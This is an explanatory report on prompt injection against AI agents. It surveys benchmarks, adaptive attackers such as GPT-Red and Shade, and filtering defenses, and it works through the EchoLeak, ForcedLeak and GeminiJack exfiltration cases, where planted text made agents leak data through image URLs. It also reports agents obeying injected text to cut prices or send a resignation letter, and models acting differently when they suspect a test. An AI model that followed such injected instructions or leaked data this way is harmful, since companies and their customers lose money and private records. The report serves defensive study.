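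Older tests are limited in a different way, because strong models now pass them. OpenAI has dropped two of its earlier injection tests, including one for connectors, because recent models score close to the maximum. Anthropic retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark for the same reason. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether tool-calling agents follow indirect injections. According to the comparison by Dziemian and colleagues, it doesn't cover coding or screen use, require concealment, or receive regular updates. A near-perfect score on a fixed set of attacks from 2024 mainly shows that a model resists those attacks, and the model may still follow newer ones.

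### Attackers that adapt to their target

Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks by interacting with models. In the coding test, Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then makes 200 attempts per scenario against the newer ones. Gray Swan has also built a stronger version, which trained for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning on and Anthropic's injection filters off:

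| Model | Earlier Shade: attempts that worked | Earlier Shade: scenarios broken | Stronger Shade: attempts that worked | Stronger Shade: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

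The stronger attacker reversed some rankings. Opus 5 was more robust than Fable 5.1 against the earlier version but much less robust against the stronger one. Anthropic regards the stronger version as a stress test with a highly permissive threat model. Shade practices on the same scenarios used in the test, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with every attempt. Still, a score on the benchmark could lead a buyer to expect these models to resist a well-prepared attacker far better than they do.

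Fable 5.1's results are also unusual because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced many of the answers. The system passes a request to Opus 4.8 when Anthropic's classifiers judge that it involves dangerous cybersecurity work. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks were on Opus 4.8's responses, and none were on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

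That result is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but it doesn't show that the model would have resisted the other attacks, because the requests that the classifiers passed to the fallback model may have included the attacks most likely to work. Customers also get the whole system, including the fallback. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2, released in November, still passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but it blocked about 60% fewer of them than Fable 5.1 in early testing. If the older model is the weak point, this change should reduce successful injections, as long as Fable 5.2 resists the attacks it now handles itself.

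The fallback probably also explains a discrepancy between Anthropic's two cards. In July, Shade's attacks on Opus 5 in the coding test succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and in 13 of the 40 scenarios. In September, they succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and in 27 scenarios. The September test was the first to include the fallback, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests. Separately, Gray Swan found that the Claude 5 runs labeled as having no extended reasoning in the earlier cards had used it.

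Attacks succeeded less often outside coding. In 14 scenarios where agents operated a screen, two of Shade's 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. In 110 web-browsing scenarios, 2.64% of attempts succeeded, but Anthropic had generated those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them to the newer models. None of these adaptive tests covers an agent that answers tickets through business tools, and the card has only the fixed benchmark for that setting. Earlier cards also included results from a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the latest model directly, but in July Anthropic was still setting one up for Opus 5.

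### What happens over many attempts

A small rate for one attempt can become a large one over many, and anyone can send the retailer more than one ticket. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single attempt fails, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* attempts fail. In OpenAI's internal test, attacks on Astra succeeded 0.21% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and about an 88% chance in 1,000. An even chance would take around 330 attempts against Astra, but only about 18 against GPT-5.6 Sol, where the success rate is 3.77%. The improvement between the two models therefore gives the retailer a lot of protection against a casual attacker, but less against someone who can automate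 sending tickets.

The published rates show, however, that real attempts are not independent. The last column of this table gives the formula's result for each model, based on its rate for one attempt.

| Model and attack set | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,130 attacks | 3.1% | – | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 1,130 attacks | 0.5% | – | 5.5% | 7.2% |
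| Claude Fable 5, 1,804 attacks | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, 1,804 attacks | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1,804 attacks | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's measured rate is about half what the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent fails 14% of the time in 22% of scenarios and never fails in the rest. Its average failure rate for one attempt is then 3.1%. After 15 attempts, the attacker has succeeded in about 90% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 20% of all scenarios. These invented figures match Sol's published rates at both 1 and 15 attempts, though other combinations could too.

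If scenario *i* has its own success rate pᵢ, the share of scenarios broken within *n* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. This share is never higher than the result of applying the formula to the average rate, and with more than one attempt it is lower whenever the rates differ. This is because further successes in a scenario the attacker has already broken don't add to the total.

The gap for Fable 5.1 comes mostly from rounding. Anthropic counted five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. With this more precise rate, the formula gives about 1.05% within 15 attempts, close to the published 1.0%. Five successful attacks are too few to show whether they cluster in particular scenarios.

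The clustering is clearer in Shade's coding test results because Shade makes so many attempts. The earlier version succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would break a scenario more than 99% of the time, so that version should have broken practically all 40 scenarios, but it broke 27. Against Sonnet 5, a success rate of 0.3% per attempt should have broken about 18 scenarios, but Shade broke seven.

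Because of the clustering, one company's risk can be well above or below the average. If the retailer's refund process resembles one of the weak scenarios in the invented example, each attempt has a 14% chance of success, and at least one of 15 attempts will very likely succeed. If it resembles one of the others, the attacker may never succeed. The retailer can't tell from a published average which case it is in, so it would have to test its own agent, with its own tools and instructions.

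Attackers also learn from earlier attempts, so each attempt isn't independent of the last. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models that they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. Once an attacker finds a text that works against such a model, the odds of success on the next ticket rise from about 1 in 200 to closer to even. Successful attacks on some models in the competition rose sharply after participants found a template that worked in many scenarios.

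If the agent reads 1,000 hostile tickets and follows the instructions in 0.21% of them on average, the expected number of successful attacks is about two, whether or not the attempts are independent. Both may come from one attacker who has found a text that works, or from two unrelated people who each succeeded by chance.

### From test rates to real attacks

All of these rates apply only once a hostile text has reached the agent. Estimating how often the retailer's agent will go wrong in a year also requires knowing how many such texts arrive. At a success rate of 0.21%, the formula gives a 10% chance of at least one success with 50 hostile tickets a year, and makes success almost certain with 5,000. The number of attempts can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

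Dziemian and colleagues cite demonstrations against commercial products, including several by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in 2024 and 2025. His targets included Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin. These cases show that indirect injection works outside test environments. They can't be used to calculate how often attacks succeed, because researchers who publish a working attack don't usually count their failed attempts. They also don't show how often criminals try.

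Real attempts may succeed less often than those in the tests, because an outsider usually has to write the text without seeing the conversation, and each failed attempt leaves a ticket that staff may notice. But attackers can make many attempts with little effort. Anthropic points out that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarizes it, with no need to choose a target. Even a success rate of one in a thousand would then give the sender access to an agent.

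Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, flagged tasks as possible tests more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behavior harder to predict. A benchmark full of planted instructions may be easier to recognize as a test than one odd paragraph in a genuine complaint. If a model is more careful during tests, its benchmark score would then overstate how well it resists injected instructions at a real support desk.

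## Training models and filtering tool results to resist injection

Developers try to lower these failure rates mainly by training models to ignore instructions in tool results and by building filters that change or check what a model reads and does. The retailer usually can't train a model itself, but it can pick a well-trained one and add filters to its own program.

### Training with an automated attacker

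This kind of training teaches the instruction hierarchy by rewarding the model for obeying the higher-ranked source when two sources conflict. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise in which a high-ranked message forbids the model to reveal a PIN and a lower-ranked message is written to extract it. A program checks the reply for the PIN, so nobody has to grade it by hand.

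Such exercises need a large supply of attacks. People write too few, and a model can learn the patterns in a small collection while staying vulnerable to everything else. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red to write them. It started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. (Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more likely.)

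GPT-Red learned through self-play, training as the attacker at the same time as several defender models. In each round, the training software picks an ordinary task for a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of one email. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send out simulated private data. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original tool result. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises. Automated checks reject any final version that breaks the rules. If the attack passes, the defender continues its task with the attack in place.

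GPT-Red earns a reward if its final attack is valid and achieves the goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task. If it didn't have to finish the task, a defender could score perfectly by refusing to do anything. As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses.

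OpenAI used the trained GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. For each attack, GPT-5.6 had to complete a task despite the injected text. To make the test harder than the training, the researchers ranked a set of attacks by how often they worked, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded some datasets and all coding-agent tasks from this training.

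The largest reported gain was on direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1, which had hierarchy training but was not trained against a strong automated attacker, resisted 5.2% of them, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's copy of the Gray Swan competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. A companion announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that the training left the model's ordinary capabilities intact and did not make it refuse legitimate requests.

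The gains were smaller on attacks, datasets and coding tasks kept out of training, where GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although grading errors explain some of the shortfall. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the competition's original dataset, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 3% of single attempts in a later Gray Swan set.

Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on images, jailbreaks, and attacks spread over several turns of conversation. It also trained on the assumption that the attacker controls one tool result or a few unprivileged files. That assumption excludes poisoned tool descriptions and groups of tickets written to work together.

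One of their trials resembled the retailer's situation. An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking messages from customers, setting prices and ordering stock. GPT-Red practiced on a simulation and then attacked the live agent with a message that falsely appeared to come from a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and canceled another customer's order. Better training might have prevented this, as might ordinary software that checked who was allowed to change prices.

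Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions a year earlier in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They found that training on attacks made Gemini harder to manipulate without noticeably reducing its other abilities. They also found that models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. They don't consider training sufficient by itself, because nobody can list every possible attack.

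A trained attacker is also a hazard. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal. *CoER* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender together on a similar principle and recommends releasing such attackers only with safeguards.

### Four kinds of filter

A filter can mark a stranger's text, scan it for injections, reduce it to the fields the task needs, or test whether a proposed tool call depends on it. Two papers compare such filters on AgentDojo, the 2024 benchmark. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) uses several models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses several, including GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack and the success rate of one family of fixed attacks.

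| Filter | Qwen3-32B: tasks completed | Qwen3-32B: attacks that worked | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 29.8% | 78.4% | 33.2% |
| Markers around tool results | 80.4% | 25.1% | 72.2% | 48.6% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 37.1% | 6.3% | 41.2% | 14.3% |
| Parsing, plus a check on long text | 45.4% | 0.1% | – | – |
| AgentSentry | – | – | 76.3% | 0.0% |

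### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting reformats the text of a document or tool result to show the model where it came from. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts markers at the beginning and end of the text, datamarking puts a special character between the words, and encoding rewrites the whole text in a standard code that the model can read. In each version, the system's instructions tell the model not to obey anything in that text.

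The Microsoft researchers tested these methods on 1,000 documents containing a simple injected instruction to reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo summarizing the documents, datamarking reduced the attack's success rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Datamarking did not measurably lower performance on four language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo noticeably worse at them, but GPT-4 still performed well.

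Those results don't hold for the agents in the table. Markers around tool results barely helped Qwen3-32B, and GPT-4o followed more injections with them than without. However, both groups of researchers tested only delimiting, which Hines and colleagues themselves advise against because an attacker who learns a company's markers can imitate them.

### Scanning for injections

An injection classifier is usually a small model trained on examples of attacks and ordinary text. It scores each tool result, and if the score is too high, the software blocks the result or removes the suspicious part.

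The table shows that ProtectAI's classifier roughly halved the number of completed tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that it intervened in 61–65% of harmless tasks, depending on the model. Even a much lower false alarm rate would burden a support desk where nearly every ticket is legitimate. If 10 of the retailer's 10,000 tickets contain attacks and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff will have to review about 100 legitimate tickets to catch at most 10 attacks.

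Classifiers can also miss attacks that differ from their training examples. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that rewrites an injection over six rounds. It gets no information about which defense is in use, only how often each version worked. A classifier called PIGuard blocked all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded when the agent used GPT-4o-mini, and 4.6% when it used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

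Attacks succeeded more often when the user described the task less precisely. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, the success rate was 17.3% when the user specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% when the user let the content determine the action. A support worker who asks the agent to "deal with" a ticket is letting the content determine the action. An injection then doesn't need to look like a command, because the agent is already looking in the ticket for things to do. The worker could reduce this risk by asking only for a refund on the kettle's order, but would lose some of the agent's convenience.

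A weak filter can score well if the model it is tested on already resists most attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed only 0.3% of the fixed attacks with no filter, so any filter tested on it would have had a near-perfect score. A vendor's figure for a filter therefore means little without the same model's attack success rate with no filter.

### Passing on only the needed fields

Tool results often contain far more than the agent needs. In the parsing method of Yu, Cheng and Liu, the model specifies in advance which data it expects from a tool, in what format and within what limits. When the result arrives, a model extracts the matching data and the software discards the rest. If the retailer's agent looks up a customer's email address, it receives the address without the delivery notes, which might contain an injection.

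This doesn't work when the agent needs a long passage, such as the body of an email it has to summarize. For these cases, the researchers added a second step that shows the passage to a model and checks whether it triggers a tool call. If it does, the model removes the text that triggered the call.

The two steps together stopped nearly all the attacks, but Qwen3-32B then completed only 45.4% of its tasks. With OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, completion fell from 61.9% to 48.5%. With extraction alone, Qwen3-32B completed 63.9% of its tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time on average over the whole test, compared with 10.3% without a filter.

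Parsing fails when the attacker supplies a false value in the right format. In the researchers' example, the agent looks up a doctor's email address to send a payment, finds an attacker's address instead, and sends the money there. The espresso machine's order number would also pass, because it is a real order number. The researchers tested only fixed attacks. The parsing model also has to read the hostile text, so an attacker who knew about the filter might be able to steer it.

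### Testing why the agent proposed a call

AgentSentry examines an agent's proposed tool call before it runs, along with a saved copy of the agent's state from just after a tool result arrived. It then either allows the call or removes part of the tool result and has the agent choose its next step again.

To do this, it reruns the agent's decision several times without executing any calls. One rerun replaces the user's request with a fixed question about whether the tool result is trying to direct the agent. If the model finds such passages, it quotes them and AgentSentry cuts them from a copy of the result. Another rerun then combines the user's real request with the cleaned copy. The main score is

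S = p(original) − p(cleaned)

where each p is the share of reruns in which the agent proposes the same call with the same arguments. Zhang and colleagues used one rerun per condition, so S is 1 if the call disappears after cleaning and 0 if it survives. AgentSentry intervenes when S is 1 and the reruns with the fixed question also point to the removed passages. It also watches for a gradual shift over three consecutive tool results.

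In one test of AgentSentry, a user asked an agent to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contained hidden instructions about the user's email. The agent first proposed to look up a contact and create the event, and it still proposed both calls when given cleaned tool results. It then proposed to read the unread email, but it no longer did so with the cleaned results. AgentSentry withheld that call, and the agent finished booking the lunch without opening the mailbox.

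With AgentSentry, none of the 949 attacks succeeded on any of the three models tested, which had followed 26–39% of them on average without protection. It intervened in only 2–5% of harmless tasks. In one part of the test, Qwen3-Max completed 92% of attacked tasks with the full system, but only 55% when AgentSentry stopped the agent at each alarm instead of cleaning the result. The extra runs take time and money. On harmless tasks, they raised the average time from 17 to 38 seconds and the number of tokens by a factor of 2.5.

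AgentSentry did worse on workflows designed to delay the harm or spread it over many steps, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. The researchers also designed attacks against AgentSentry's own mechanisms. Of the 19 that worked on an unprotected agent, two also worked against AgentSentry, and both supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact. AgentSentry looks for text that tries to direct the agent and doesn't check whether facts are true, so a customer who merely states that the espresso machine is due a refund could get past it, as they could with parsing.

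### How published defenses held up

These filters mostly got their best scores against attacks that weren't designed to beat them. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested how 12 published defenses against prompt injection or jailbreaking perform when the attacker adapts (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Some of the defenses changed the prompt, as spotlighting does, and others trained the model on collections of attacks. The rest used classifiers, or checks that depend on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know.

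Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses, although the originally reported rates were mostly near zero. The attack success rate against Spotlighting rose from about 1% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks to above 95%, and the rate against a model specially trained to resist injection rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks also got past three of the four classifiers more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. In a separate attack competition, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated method succeeded in 69% of them.

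The study shows that the original tests were too weak, but its success rates don't predict how often a stranger would succeed against a particular company. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defense could be beaten, regardless of the effort, so they assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power who, in the classifier tests, could also see the classifier's confidence. Ma and colleagues gave their attacker far less information, and its 28.0% success rate against PIGuard was well below 71%. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with an attacker's resources affecting the success rate.

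The results for trained models also don't apply directly to GPT-5.6. The defenses that failed were trained on attacks prepared in advance. In earlier work on image recognition, the only training that gave meaningful protection generated new attacks against the model as it learned. GPT-Red's self-play generates such attacks against the defenders that train alongside it. GPT-5.6, however, was trained on attacks that GPT-Red generated after GPT-Red's own training, so it is less clear how much of that protection GPT-5.6 gained.

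### Raising the attacker's cost

Developers who defend these methods no longer promise complete protection. OpenAI writes in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. It aims to find new attacks before criminals do, retrain the model on them and repair the safeguards around it. In one case, its automated attacker planted an email in a test inbox. When the user asked the browser agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI found this kind of attack internally and released a newly trained model in response.

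Results from later models support part of this argument, since far fewer of Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing has changed too. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) evaluates its own defense against six adaptive attack methods, although on only 40 test cases.

The other part of the argument is that layers of defense multiply the attacker's difficulties. If a filter sits in front of a model, an attack has to get past both:

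P(success) = P(filter misses it) × P(model follows it, given that the filter missed it)

Suppose the filter misses 10% of attacks and the model follows 1%. If the two fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks succeed. But an injection written like ordinary business correspondence may be hard for both to recognize. If the model follows 8% of the attacks that the filter misses, 0.8% succeed, which is only slightly below the 1% that would succeed without a filter. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when they combined several classifiers. But they consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may well send most of the hostile tickets a retailer receives.

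Making an attack harder deters an attacker only if the effort required exceeds what the attack is worth to them. Few people would work for weeks to get one espresso machine refunded, but someone might do so to get the retailer's whole customer database.

### When one failure is costly

Whether a low failure rate is low enough depends on the damage a single failure can do. A rough estimate of the yearly loss is

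expected loss = N × p × L

where N is the number of hostile tickets, p the share that succeed and L the loss from each success. With 1,000 hostile tickets and a rate of 0.1%, the retailer should expect about one success a year. If the agent can only issue refunds of up to $60, that is a minor expense. If it can also delete customer records or email them to anyone, the same rate could mean a loss that the retailer can't recover from. The average is then of little comfort, because the retailer has to survive the year in which the failure happens.

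The value of p is also less certain than a published figure suggests. None of the 949 attacks tested against AgentSentry succeeded, but that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39%, or about four successes in 1,000 tickets. That limit applies only to attacks like those tested, and real attackers can use different ones.

A low measured rate is a good reason to prefer one model or filter over another, and it can justify letting an agent act alone where mistakes are small and easy to reverse. It can't justify relying only on the model's judgment to prevent a loss the retailer couldn't absorb. Even small refunds need a limit on the total as well as on each payment, because an attacker who finds a text that works can send it again. At $60 each, 500 successful tickets would cost $30,000.

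## How an agent that can read business data leaks it

For the retailer, a leak of the whole customer database could be a loss of that kind. But if an attacker gets the agent to list private records in an answer, that answer goes to the support worker. To steal the records, the attacker still has to get them sent somewhere the attacker can read them, which security researchers call exfiltration. Ordinary software can block this step even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions.

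### The three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent can access private data, it reads untrusted content, and it has a way to send data out. The retailer's agent meets all three, since it searches customer records, reads tickets from strangers and sends email to any address. A single connector can also meet all three, as GitHub's official MCP server did. It could read private code, read public reports that anyone could file, and expose the private code through the changes it proposed.

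Removing any one condition closes this path. Without access to customer records, the support agent could still answer questions from the public help pages, but an attacker could not use a hostile ticket to extract anything private. If the agent read only fields that outsiders can't fill in, such as order totals, an attacker could not instruct it. If the agent had no email tool or web access and its answers appeared only as plain text on the worker's screen, an attacker could corrupt a summary but would not receive any data.

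A support agent is not much use if it can't read tickets or look up customers, so Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three conditions to restrict. (The Rule of Two, a later guideline, extends this reasoning to agents that change data.) Ticket text that reaches an agent through another agent's notes or a customer record also counts as untrusted content, so an agent can meet all three conditions without opening a ticket.

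Telling the model to keep data private doesn't reliably prevent leaks. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested agents that held a secret, read outside content and could call tools. A rule against revealing the secret "in any form" reduced the leak rate from 31.9% to zero, but when the rule named specific behaviors without that general clause, the rate was 48.8%. A model that leaked in up to 100% of trials through the developer interface leaked in none of 48 valid trials in the ChatGPT product. The tests didn't show which part of the product made the difference.

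Anthropic has stronger results for Claude Code, its coding agent, in a mode where software checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that such a check could catch a malicious software package if a project's instructions present it as a normal part of testing. The agent could also have a small failure rate that 720 attempts didn't reveal, and a single successful injection could expose the whole database.

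### Ways out that don't look like sending

The obvious way for an agent to leak data is by email, but any request for a web page or image can also carry data, because the request includes the full web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. If an agent builds an address that contains a customer's name and something then requests it, the name appears in the log of whoever runs the site, even if the site returns nothing.

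An image in the agent's answer can leak data as soon as the answer appears, because browsers load images automatically. A link normally leaks data only if the user clicks it, but the security firm PromptArmor points out that Slack and Telegram fetch previews of links in messages, so an agent that answers through these apps can leak data without a click.

An agent may leak data without the user seeing anything wrong. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an agent system that automatically previewed web addresses, and injected text caused an unintended outgoing request in about 89% of runs. In 95% of the successful attacks, checks on the agent's answer detected no problem. Splitting the data across several requests made each one less conspicuous but the attack much less reliable. To detect leaks, a company should therefore read the agent's answers and also monitor its network requests, comparing them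 over a whole session.

Search queries can also carry data out. Willison describes a September 2025 attack on the AI agent in Notion, a workplace document service. Hidden text in a PDF led the agent to collect client names and revenue figures and put them in a web address on the attacker's site. The agent's search tool accepted web addresses as well as queries, so searching for that address sent the data to the attacker.

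An agent can also leak data through a message to its own user. In May 2026, researchers found that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's inbox without approval. Those emails could contain external images, which sent data to an attacker when the user opened the message. The data could include download links for the user's files. An agent with write access can also copy private data into a shared record that outsiders can read.

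### Why a read-only agent may still leak

An agent that can't change a company's records is usually called read-only, but it can still reveal business data to the servers that receive its requests. A tool that fetches web pages sends an address each time, and that address can contain the data. The software that displays the agent's answer can also make requests, even if the agent has no web tool.

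OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack in which outside researchers planted an email about a company restructuring that told ChatGPT to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. When the user asked only for deep research on the day's emails, the attack worked in 50% of tests. OpenAI analyzes such cases in terms of a source, through which an attacker influences the agent, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A research tool can be the sink in a read-only agent.

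If the retailer removes the tools for email, refunds and record updates, the agent can only read tickets and search customers. A ticket could still cause a leak if the worker's chat window loads images from outside servers. To find out whether a read-only agent can leak data, the retailer would need to list every server that can receive a request because of something the agent wrote.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

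Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the email, files and chats they can access. The research group Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending an employee one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) traces how the data left.

The email was written as if its instructions were for the employee, and it never mentioned AI. Microsoft's injection classifier let it through. The email also covered many office subjects, so that Copilot would retrieve it for a wide range of questions. When the employee later asked about one of these subjects, the email entered Copilot's context together with internal material. Copilot's answer then included an image whose address contained sensitive data from that context.

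Two more safeguards should have stopped the leak. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed some ways of writing them. The chat page also let the browser load images only from approved domains, most of them Microsoft's own. One of these, a Microsoft Teams domain, hosted a service that would fetch any address it received. The browser sent the request to this service, which forwarded it with the data to the attacker's server. Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question.

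Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers that May and disclosed it on June 11, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft confirmed to Aim Labs that the flaw had affected no customers. The flaw's public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organizations rated the loss of confidentiality as high, but Microsoft also counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a limited ability to alter data.

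Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the kinds of links and images used in the attack from outside content. They also assess which defenses would have stopped each step. They expect that labeling outside text as untrusted would have helped against the injection but not the automatic image request, which strict limits on the browser would have blocked. This assessment is theoretical, since they worked from public reports and ran no tests, but it fits the sequence of events, because the model had already followed the attacker's instructions when the browser requested the image.

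### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

ForcedLeak started with a form on a company's public website. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature saves what visitors enter as sales leads in the company's customer database. Employees can then ask Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, about those leads. According to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, the form's description field accepted 42,000 characters, which left plenty of room for an attacker's instructions.

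Researchers at Noma Security submitted a lead with planted text. When an employee asked about the lead, Salesforce's agent, Agentforce, read the text, looked up the email addresses of other leads and put them in an image URL. Salesforce allowed its pages to load images only from listed domains, but one of those domains had expired. The researchers registered it and, as Willison recounts, received the lead data in their server's log.

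Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce deployed a fix on September 8, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the severity score rose from 9.1 to 9.4. The documented leak is the researchers' own demonstration, and SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes theft from customers only as a possibility.

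Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and began to block agents from sending output to addresses not on a trusted list, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. This closed the route Noma had used to get data out, but strangers could still write text that the agent would read. In April 2026, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) recorded that Capsule Security had found more ways to extract company data through public forms, in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft issued patches.

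### GeminiJack in Google's enterprise search

Gemini Enterprise lets employees search their company's email, calendars and documents with one question. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, Noma found a flaw in Gemini Enterprise and the related Vertex AI Search in June 2025 and reported it the same day.

The attacker shared a document, sent an email or issued a calendar invitation that contained instructions for Gemini. Later, an employee ran a routine search that retrieved this text. Gemini followed the instructions, gathered material from the company's other sources and put it in the web address of an external image. When the employee's browser requested the image, it sent the data to the attacker. One shared document could expose material from mailboxes and calendars that the attacker had no permission to open.

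Google has since fixed the flaw, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. TechNadu's *New AI-Native Threat* calls it critical but gives no numerical score. As with ForcedLeak, the press reports describe potential attacks. For example, SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* says attackers "could have" exploited the flaw.

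In all three cases the data left as part of an image's address, so none of the agents needed a tool for sending messages. No victims are known, which is reassuring about these particular flaws, but it is weak evidence that nobody has stolen data this way, because an employee would have seen at most a broken image.

### Blocking images and limiting domains

The simplest control is to stop the interface from loading outside images. Microsoft did this for Bing Chat in May 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Johann Rehberger's security blog, Embrace The Red. It used a content security policy, which tells the browser where a page may load images and other material from. Google has made a similar change to Gemini, which Tenable found no longer displays outside images and links as it once did.

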